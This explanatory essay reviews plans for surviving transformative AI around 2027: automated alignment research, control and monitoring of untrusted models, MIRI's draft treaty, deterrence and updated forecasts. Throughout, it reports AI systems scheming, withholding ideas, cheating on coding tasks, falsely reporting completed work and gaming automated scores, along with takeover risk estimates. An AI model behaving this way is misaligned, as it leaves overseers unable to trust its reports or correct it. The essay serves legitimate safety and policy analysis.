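Short timelines helped his case in one respect. If AI able to do alignment research arrived soon, it would probably resemble current models, which he thought were "quite unlikely" to be scheming. If the new systems did scheme, developers might detect it and retrain them. As a last resort, developers might get useful work from schemers by checking everything very strictly, but he found this frightening and wanted it to be temporary. Even strict checks, which can reject bad research, can't reveal a good idea that a model has withheld.

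Much depends on whether building an alignment MVP requires major conceptual advances. Carlsmith was "cautiously optimistic" that it doesn't, but he accepted that somebody would still have to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement about whether the MVP was safe.

### How honest systems could still mislead

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute think the plan could fail at this last judgement. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argued that people could end up confident in a dangerous system even if the AIs doing the research were not scheming. In the programme they imagined, each generation of AI helps to produce the evidence that the next generation is safe.

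Training on human approval rewards work that looks right, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An AI might name a file containing a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cited results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had finished such a task.

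People can also draw the wrong conclusion from correct studies if they combine them badly. Suppose ten studies all indicate that a new model is safe, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail. Copies of one AI share their training, so their studies are likely to share more hidden assumptions than studies by ten separate human teams. Debate and similar methods do not solve this problem, because they were designed for arguments whose parts are easy to recombine.

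Science usually corrects its mistakes eventually. Physicists once believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Alignment researchers may not have time to correct their mistakes, because a company could release a misaligned model before later work exposed the error.

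This objection applies more to letting AI make the final judgement than to letting it run experiments. Companies could leave the final judgement to people, but AI systems may produce far more research than people can read, and if people ask an AI to choose the most important studies, they have to trust its judgement again. Bowkis and colleagues suggested having an AI regularly condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check, but they had not tested this.

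### Google DeepMind's approach

Two leading developers included versions of this idea in their 2025 plans. In April, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. Stronger theoretical guarantees might not be ready by then, so they favoured safety measures that a company could quickly add to its existing training methods.

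They also thought an intelligence explosion might leave people very little time to notice new problems. In that case, AI might have to take on more of the safety work. They wrote that a developer could adapt the approach to produce an automated safety researcher, though that was not its main purpose.

The approach has two lines of defence. To build an aligned model, people use AI to help them judge the model's answers, then train the model on those better judgements. In case this fails, the company treats the model like an employee it doesn't trust, limiting its access and monitoring what it does.

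Shah and colleagues assumed that AI would improve without large jumps as computing power and research effort increased, so developers could test their methods at each step. They did not assume the steps would be far apart. If automated researchers greatly increased research effort, a company might pass through several steps in a few weeks. Gradual progress would then help only if the people or AI systems doing the tests could keep up. The approach covers AI up to about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves superintelligence for later work.

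### Anthropic's "bumpers"

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) is more directly about producing AI that can safely do alignment research. The name refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Since Anthropic did not expect researchers to understand alignment well enough in time, it proposed a loop of trial and error:

1. Train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless with current methods.
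2. Test it for misalignment in many different ways, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour and tools that examine its internal activity.
3. If there is a warning sign, look for the cause, for example in the training tasks.
4. Go back to a version from before the problem, change the training and try again.
5. Once the tests find nothing, start using the model, but keep monitoring it and return to step 3 if a new warning sign appears.

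The plan depended on a hypothesis about short timelines. Anthropic expected that the loop would probably end after fairly few attempts, and that a model that got through it would very likely be aligned. If the attempts kept failing in the same way, the company would change its plan and explain why alignment looked so difficult. It had already used a small version of the loop. When partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, Anthropic adjusted the training and partly fixed the problem.

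Repeating the loop makes a passing result less reliable. Suppose the tests miss 5% of misaligned models, and every attempt produces a misaligned model. After 20 attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one has passed. Finding the real cause of each problem reduces this danger, because the next attempt is then more likely to produce an aligned model. Anthropic thought that a company with a full set of excellent, varied tests might be able to repeat the loop thousands of times. With only two or three kinds of test, even a handful of attempts could let a misaligned model through. Anthropic also wanted researchers to build misaligned models on purpose and try to get them past the tests.

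Anthropic designed the loop for systems about as capable as human experts. It expected the loop to become unreliable for much more capable systems, and hoped that automated researchers would have found something better by then. The loop could give the company reasons to trust those researchers' intentions, but it would not show whether their research was correct.

### Experiments in alignment research

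By 2026, models were good enough for companies to test parts of the idea. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on the problem Aschenbrenner had studied at OpenAI, in which a weak model has to train a stronger one. In the experiment's scoring, 0 means that the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means that it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

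Two human researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

Their best method also worked on new sets of mathematics problems (0.94) and coding problems (0.47), but their second-best made the results on coding worse. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also describe trying one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model that Anthropic sells. The method improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance.

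Some of the agents cheated. One told the strong model to ignore the teacher and pick the most common answer to a mathematics problem, because that answer was usually correct. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. Wen and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty in alignment research was shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing measurements that AI systems could not game. This supports Carlsmith's concern about evaluation, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen a problem with a clear score.

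In an August 2026 experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a separate program scored the result.

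The best methods closed between 26% (flattery) and 96% (gaming the task) of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. They also worked on tests that the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison favored the agents, because they could learn from roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers each submitted an idea without seeing how it scored.

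In a test closer to what the plans require, Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had been improving its methods against the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only ten known problems. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extended training on other tasks.

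The agents could work only on problems that had a test. Some serious failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, so each attempt to fix them would take much longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues worried that alignment would therefore improve more slowly than capabilities.

Both experiments also bear on the warning about hidden links between studies. In April, agents that did not receive different starting points soon settled on similar ideas. In August, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery relied on the same published technique. The agents also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope that it would score higher by chance. Their written reasoning often revealed the cheating, but Anthropic warned that future models might be harder to monitor.

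### Can models judge which research is worth doing?

Doing good research also means choosing good experiments, a skill researchers call taste. In August 2026, Anthropic tested models' taste by showing them 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Researchers' own preferences at first matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Discussion and the removal of less confident judgements raised this to 68%. Anthropic separately estimated that researchers would agree with the answers for the final 92 pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the answers 60% of the time. A model trained to match these preferences would also learn any mistakes the researchers shared.

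*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoided this problem by measuring results instead of opinions. It used eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist attempts to misuse it. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model with the best attempt by human experts, 24 of whom worked under the same limits, with at least two on each task.

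Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, so it could match their results with less than half the chip time. The plausible range was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results continued to double about every 15 months, without a similar speedup.

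None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. Neither did the experts' submissions, so this may reflect the tasks as much as the models. The models were clearly weak at judging whether a result was real. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

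In the test most relevant to alignment, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5.0 became about half as efficient. With only four tasks, this could have been chance, but Carlsmith's analysis would predict it. The older Opus 4.5 lost a similar share of its efficiency, so the test gave no sign that models were improving more slowly on unclear tasks. TasteVal also did not measure whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. Its results are therefore better evidence that AI can speed up capabilities research than that it can do the conceptual part of alignment.

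### How long the opportunity might last

Developers need AI that is capable enough to help but that they can still check. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued that current models were fairly well aligned partly because people could still read what they did and correct them. He expected harder problems once models became more capable than the people overseeing them, or were trained for a long time on tasks such as running a business, which could reward gathering money and power.

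Hubinger called it "a very good plan" to use the best models available before that point as alignment researchers. But he wanted people to keep working on the hard problems. Building a trustworthy automated researcher might require solving some of those problems first, and people who had not studied them would struggle to judge whether the AI was making progress. A company in a race might also leave too little time at the end. He favoured safeguards that would let researchers get useful work even from a partly misaligned model, because these could extend the period of safe use.

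Another argument, made in March 2026, was that commercial pressure would impose a limit of about twelve months. The leading AI companies were expected to go public soon, and shareholders would want the best models used for products. Safety staff could object while they were hard to replace, but automating their research would weaken their position. A company might therefore lose the will to spend computing power on alignment just as its models became useful for it. The twelve-month figure was little more than a guess about when companies would go public. The conflict over computing power is real whatever the date, because the models best suited to alignment research can also earn the most money.

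Carlsmith thought people would have to provide enough time and computing power, and he had no technical answer to a shortage of either. He called it "extremely dangerous" to rush through automated alignment research during an intelligence explosion. He did not want to count on the alternatives, which included alignment turning out to be easy, a long global pause, and using AI to create digital copies of human brains that could do the research. Automated research could shorten the delay a developer needs, but the developer would still have to slow down, and its rivals might not.

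## 2025: The dispute over whether treaties must be dropped

If all developers slowed down together, none would fall behind the others, and automated researchers would have longer to work on alignment. That would take an agreement between governments, above all the United States and China. Hobbhahn assumed there would be no major treaty, Aschenbrenner called the hope for one "fanciful", and in *AI 2027* the talks fail. The arguments for leaving treaties and new institutions out of a plan are that they take too long and that governments did not want them.

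If treaties are slow by nature, a change of mind in Washington or Beijing in 2026 would come too late. But if they are slow because governments are reluctant, frightened governments might finish one in months, so it would make sense to have a draft ready.

### How long agreements have taken

| Measure | First step | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish proposal, October 1958 | March 1970 | 11 years |
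| INF Treaty on medium-range missiles | American proposal, 1981 | June 1988 | More than 6 years |
| EU AI Act | Commission proposal, April 2021 | August 2024 | 3 years |
| The Act's duties for high-risk systems | Same proposal | December 2027 and August 2028 | About 7 years |
| EU amendment postponing those duties | Proposal, November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |

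Most of the time it took to conclude the two arms treaties passed before the superpowers agreed on what they wanted, so the treaties may be less hopeless as models for a 2027 deadline than they look. In the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, nearly seven years separate the Irish proposal from the first American draft. The United States and the Soviet Union introduced identical drafts in August 1967 and signed the treaty ten months later. Ratification took another 20 months.

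The INF Treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Reagan Library (1988) traces it to a proposal President Reagan made in 1981. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, and no talks took place in 1984. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on limits at Reykjavik in October 1986. The United States presented a draft in March 1987, and they signed the treaty nine months later, with the strictest inspection rules of any nuclear arms control agreement until then. Negotiators can therefore settle verification quickly once leaders want a deal, but these negotiators had been discussing the missiles since 1980, and nobody had similar experience with AI chips.

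The EU AI Act did not need any rival's consent, but its most demanding rules will still take about seven years to come into effect. The duties for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and border control, were due to apply in August 2026 but have been postponed. The law firm CMS attributes the postponement to late technical standards and guidance and to delays in setting up national authorities.

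The EU moved much faster when its own deadline approached. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* describes nine hours of negotiations that ended in a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the duties would have applied. It mainly delayed rules, but it also added some. A summary by Slovenia's regulator AKOS, *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, lists a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, starting on 2 December 2026.

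Governments have acted even faster after crises. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed its secret nuclear weapons programme, the UN Security Council took about five weeks to order the programme's elimination and send in inspectors. After Chernobyl, governments took five months to agree on a convention requiring them to warn each other of nuclear accidents, and it entered into force a month later. These are imperfect precedents for an AI treaty, because Iraq had just lost a war and governments give up little by promising to report accidents. A treaty to slow AI would require the two strongest countries to give up something they both value.

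At the AI Act's pace, a measure proposed in January 2025 would enter into force in spring 2028. The lead-time argument is therefore strong against building a complete system of regulation or inspection from scratch. It is weaker against a narrow agreement whose text is already prepared, since the INF Treaty entered into force 15 months after the 1987 draft.

The claim about political will was accurate in 2025, and even people who wanted a halt accepted it. It was less safe to assume that it would stay true for the next two years. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as Axios reported. That September some world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and asked for practical measures. The speeches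 fell far short of a signed treaty, but they went further than most of the 2027 plans had allowed for.

### Stopping as the only plan

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group, also thought superintelligence might be close, but concluded that plans must include a way to stop its development, because nothing else could work if researchers cannot solve alignment in time. In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a report on how governments could prohibit superintelligence, with a draft treaty of fifteen articles.

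In the report, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argued that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Tens of thousands of people had recently signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt that could last for decades. They accepted that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but did not think anyone could know in advance that this would be enough.

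Scher and colleagues rejected the argument that automated alignment research could justify a shorter halt. They argued that the first AI systems able to do research might be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous if misaligned. They thought such a plan might work if companies became much more cautious, but called relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

How persuasive this is depends mostly on how hard alignment is. Someone who shares Carlsmith's cautious optimism may think a halt of several decades would give up an enormous amount of medical and economic progress. Scher and colleagues gave reasons to expect difficulty, such as models that cheat and lie despite their developers' efforts, but did not try to prove that alignment would fail. Their argument holds if the chance of failure is substantial and a halt would not create comparable dangers.

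### How the prohibition would work

The draft treaty limits training by the number of arithmetic operations used. Anyone may train a model with fewer than 10²² operations. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty prohibits larger training runs and sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ for further training of existing models.

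These limits would stop companies from repeating many of their earlier training runs. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about four times the computation the ceiling allows. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) counts about 30 models that had used more than ten times the ceiling by 2025, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using these models, because the treaty mainly restricts creating more capable ones.

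A limit on computer clusters makes the training limit enforceable. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations at full speed, or four years at half speed.

Someone could get around this by linking small clusters. Fifty of them running at half speed could reach the ceiling in about a month. Better algorithms would also weaken the limit. After three more years of the threefold yearly gains that Scher and colleagues cited, 16 chips could do what had once required 432. The treaty therefore also restricts research on training across separate sites, faster AI chips and more efficient ways to train general-purpose models.

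Chips are easier to control than research. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines TSMC needs. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory, and governments could look for older ones through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and tip-offs. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this, but Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the draft suggests a similar arrangement.

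A new algorithm leaves much less physical evidence. Scher and colleagues estimated that only thousands or tens of thousands of people had the skills to advance the leading models, so inspectors could interview them and watch for experts disappearing into secret projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance. Most of the methods that depend on watching people would lose their value if AI systems could do the research themselves.

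The United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council. Given credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, signatories could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, carry out limited cyber or military attacks. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and let the others ensure it could not build superintelligence afterward. This is much stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in January 2003 with one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993.

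The council decides by consensus, so either country could block a ruling against itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and decide alone whether to act. The draft makes undetected cheating less likely, but the two nuclear powers could still end up in a confrontation.

Scher and colleagues admitted other drawbacks. Inspections might expose industrial or military secrets, the United States would give up its technological lead, and governments might abuse their powers over chips and researchers. They thought a race would create a greater danger of authoritarian rule than a treaty would, because a handful of people might control an aligned superintelligence.

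MIRI did not expect governments to adopt the whole draft treaty at once. It suggests that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI for attacks such as hacking critical infrastructure, and by tracking chips within their own borders. They would then open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs, before negotiating limits and testing inspection methods together. The first steps could fit a 2027 deadline, but the full treaty probably could not. START I, a nuclear arms treaty that supplied some of the draft's inspection rules, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. MIRI's plan therefore depends on a crisis or a sudden change of opinion, just as company plans depend on alignment proving manageable.

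### The danger of waiting

Barnett (2026) argued in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, that if a plan postpones diplomacy, governments might not be able to return to it later. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but a small cluster can run the finished model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. A government could delete a dangerous model and still have no way to prove to a rival that no copies remained.

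If a model could automate AI research, a treaty would have to control how people used even small clusters, as well as who trained new models. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to postpone a deal with China, because automated researchers would already exist by the time he wanted to offer one, and inspectors would have a much harder task than they would have had a few years earlier.

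Barnett recommended measures that would not slow AI development themselves:

- recording where AI chips are and requiring new ones to report their location
- encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips
- developing reliable ways to tell training from ordinary use
- requiring companies to report new capabilities, and protecting whistleblowers
- exchanging information with China about the location of large data centres

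These measures would also help a government that wanted only to slow AI or enforce safety rules. Barnett admitted that nobody could identify the point of no return in advance. He took this as a reason to act early, but the same uncertainty makes it harder to persuade an official who has to justify the burden today. Still, most of the measures demand much less than a halt would, and short timelines make them more urgent.

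### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a way to restrain the race without a treaty. They expected that if one country came close to a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals might hack a training run first, and bomb the data centre if that failed. Knowing this, each country would hesitate to race. They called the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and said that describing it did not mean advocating attacks.

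Deterrence avoids the lead-time problem because countries can already hack and bomb each other. It also needs less trust than a treaty, although each country still has to know roughly what the other is building. If research moved as fast as it does under Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, a country that learned of its rival's progress a month late might already have lost the chance to respond.

The main objection is that sabotage could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but warns of military escalation, and it expects deterrence to slow AI progress, not stop it permanently. It adds that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage covertly, only the threat of missile attacks would remain as a deterrent.

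This conflicts with the security measures in the other plans. An isolated, heavily guarded data centre would protect model weights from theft, but it would also make covert sabotage harder and push a worried rival toward more violent options. A government that wanted both strong security and stable deterrence would have to let its rival see enough to be reassured, which would bring back the verification problem that deterrence was supposed to avoid.

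### Plans A to D

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt sorted plans for dealing with misalignment by how much political will they require. More political will allows more time for safety work before AI systems become far more capable than people. Greenblatt also gave rough personal estimates of the chance that AI would take over under each plan.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety | Estimated risk of takeover |
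|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, through a strong international agreement | About 10 years | Below 10% |
| B | The US government, by protecting American companies' lead | 1 to 3 years | A little over 10% |
| C | The leading company, by spending much of its own lead | 2 to 9 months | About 20% |
| D | A few dozen employees at most, in a company that will not slow down much | Little or none | Nearly half |

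Greenblatt thought the situation in Plan D was the most likely. In that case, a small group might get about 3% of the company's computing power for safety, and would have to choose measures that require very little from the company.

Aschenbrenner's national project is a version of Plan B, though he imagined spending only about six months of its lead on safety. The company Hobbhahn imagined, which would accept a delay of at most three months, belongs near the lower end of Plan C. Bowman and Clymer also wrote mainly for such a company, though Clymer preferred an agreed pause whenever one was possible. Many of Hobbhahn's measures would still be useful in Plan D, because a few employees could build monitors or test for scheming without persuading their leaders to stop.

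The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* moves between categories. OpenBrain begins close to Plan D. After the whistleblower's leak, it gets the government support described in Plan B, but its delay of about three months is no longer than Plan C would allow.

MIRI's proposal needs at least as much political will as Plan A but uses the delay differently. In Plan A, developers keep building more capable AI, slowly and under supervision. MIRI wants to stop before AI can automate research, and to resume only when there is strong evidence that alignment methods work. *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't fit any of the four plans well, because its delay would come from fear of an attack, and nobody has agreed how long it should last or what to do with it.

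On Greenblatt's estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan C reduces the risk by more than moving from Plan C to Plan A. This supports Hobbhahn's decision to write for companies, especially if persuading one company's leaders is easier than persuading two governments. But the comparison depends on how much each extra year of work improves the chance of success. Supporters of a supervised slowdown expect a decade of careful effort to go fairly well. Sceptics think developers would spend much of that decade avoiding the hardest parts of alignment. If they are right, the risk in Plan A would be far higher than Greenblatt's estimate, and a few months in Plan C would achieve very little.

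## 2026: How far events followed the forecasts

How much time the plans have left depends on whether transformative AI is still on course for 2027. *AI 2027* made dated, numerical predictions, and its authors checked their accuracy twice in 2026. Other people have revisited the predictions in "Situational Awareness".

### Grading the scenario's first year

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares 15 numerical predictions with events. The project gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means that events kept up with the scenario and 50% means that they moved half as fast. Seven of the predictions concerned computing power. To keep these from dominating the result, the project averaged within each category first and then across categories. This gave a pace of 58% to 66%, which it summarised as roughly 65%. A plain average of all the predictions would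 have given 75%.

The 65% is the speed of progress relative to the scenario, not the share of predictions that came true. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The start of 2027 is 21 months after the scenario came out in April 2025. At 65% of the speed, the same progress takes 32 months, which moves the start of 2027 to December 2027. The same calculation moves the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, so they adjusted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

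| Quantity | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's lead over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
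| Speed-up of AI research from AI | 1.5 times in early 2026 | Behind |

The length of coding tasks that models could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the line on their published graph, which contained an error.

The speed-up of AI research, the most important of these quantities, was behind the forecast mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. As a result, their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as the story's starting level.

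Forecasters generally expected higher benchmark scores in 2025 than models achieved, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that this shouldn't change their views much. Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to take a long time, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work.

By August, AI Futures Project put the pace of events at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. Part of this rise may come from a change of method, since the group had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including an inaccurate one for SWE-bench. The revenue forecast was a clearer success. The scenario had the leading company earning $55 billion a year in 2026, and Anthropic had reached a yearly rate of $47 billion by May, according to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026). The main miss was the forecast that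 China's government would merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which the group saw no sign of. The scenario was about right that the best Chinese models would be six months behind, as the measured gap was roughly seven months.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) compared events with the story in *AI 2027* rather than with its numbers. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed the most cautious dates to the scenario's timeline forecast. In the story, a model trained to write code also becomes good at hacking, and the company keeps a later model to itself. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, an ability that came from general improvements in coding, and gave only about 40 organisations access to the model. The politics matched less well, because the fictional company gets on well with the Pentagon,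 whereas the real Pentagon called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" until a judge blocked the designation. Hits are easier to notice than misses in such a comparison, and FutureSearch admitted that it had no way to count them. It moved its own date for a superhuman coder by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

### How the authors' dates moved

These are the authors' medians for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

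| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2028 | Little change |

AI Futures Project later explained that Lifland had corrected errors in its model in the summer of 2025. METR had also run a trial in which programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. In December the team replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

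Forecast dates moved earlier again in April 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when AI would become an "automated coder", meaning that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had previously thought that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every five and a half months. Measurements of new models and a revised version of METR's test persuaded Kokotajlo that the figure was four months, and Lifland that it was four and a half. Kokotajlo also judged, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, that an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, rather than the three years he had previously assumed.

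For the August update, the team added a method based on coding speed. If AI makes programmers twice as fast, the gain over working without it is 1. Kokotajlo estimated that this gain doubles every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers once the speed-up reached 20, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. The team's fuller model gives an earlier date because its doublings get shorter over time.

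The weak point is the starting figure for the speed-up from AI, which Kokotajlo set at a factor of 2. A METR study found a factor of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In a survey that April, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at a factor of about 4.

Methods based on task length, coding speed and company revenue all gave similar dates for the arrival of an automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he supplied the estimates for all three methods and the team acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced its choices.

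Kokotajlo and Lifland worked with the same data, but their forecasts differed by years. AI Futures Project attributed most of their disagreement about the period after coding is automated to different estimates of how fast AI improves at choosing good experiments. When Lifland put his own figure for this into Kokotajlo's forecast, the time from an automated coder to superintelligence grew from 1 year to 1.75 years.

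### "Situational Awareness" after two years

Nathan Delisle audited Aschenbrenner's trendlines in June 2025 and found them roughly right, with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the line. In March 2026 Jamie Harris reviewed the whole series and found that models had met the benchmarks, but without the shocking leap in ability that Aschenbrenner had described. Harris also found that AI revenue was no more than $60 billion a year, compared with the figure of about $100 billion in Aschenbrenner's sketch. By July, however, Wiblin reported that OpenAI and Anthropic together were on track for more than $200 billion a year by December.

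A third reviewer published a scorecard in mid-2026, two years after the essays. The reviewer disclosed running a website built around the scorecard and using Claude for much of the research and drafting. Of eight predictions, the reviewer rated three as on track: the growth of effective computing power, the rise in investment, and models that outperform college graduates. The reviewer left AGI by 2027 and a government AI project open, and considered it too early to grade the intelligence explosion and superintelligence.

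It marks only one prediction wrong. Aschenbrenner had expected open-weight models, which anyone can download, to fade as American companies kept their best ideas secret. Instead, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were three to six months behind the best closed models and far cheaper.

A commenter replied that open models were still well behind, that investors were clearly backing closed ones, and that the gap was large enough to keep an arms race urgent. The reviewer conceded that "wrong" overstated the forecast's error, but argued that secrecy only gains time if it fails within months.

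Later measurements support the reviewer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability. Open models have clearly not faded, though the commenter is right that a lead exists, and it may be longer than these figures suggest because companies hold back some of their strongest models. Even so, Aschenbrenner imagined the United States spending six months of a two-year lead on safety, and a gap this small leaves much less time for that.

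### AI research in autumn 2026

The largest change in the forecasts came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7, which put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI, would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had put even odds on this happening before 2029. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog noticed that his most likely year for expert-level AI had just moved from 2027 to 2028.

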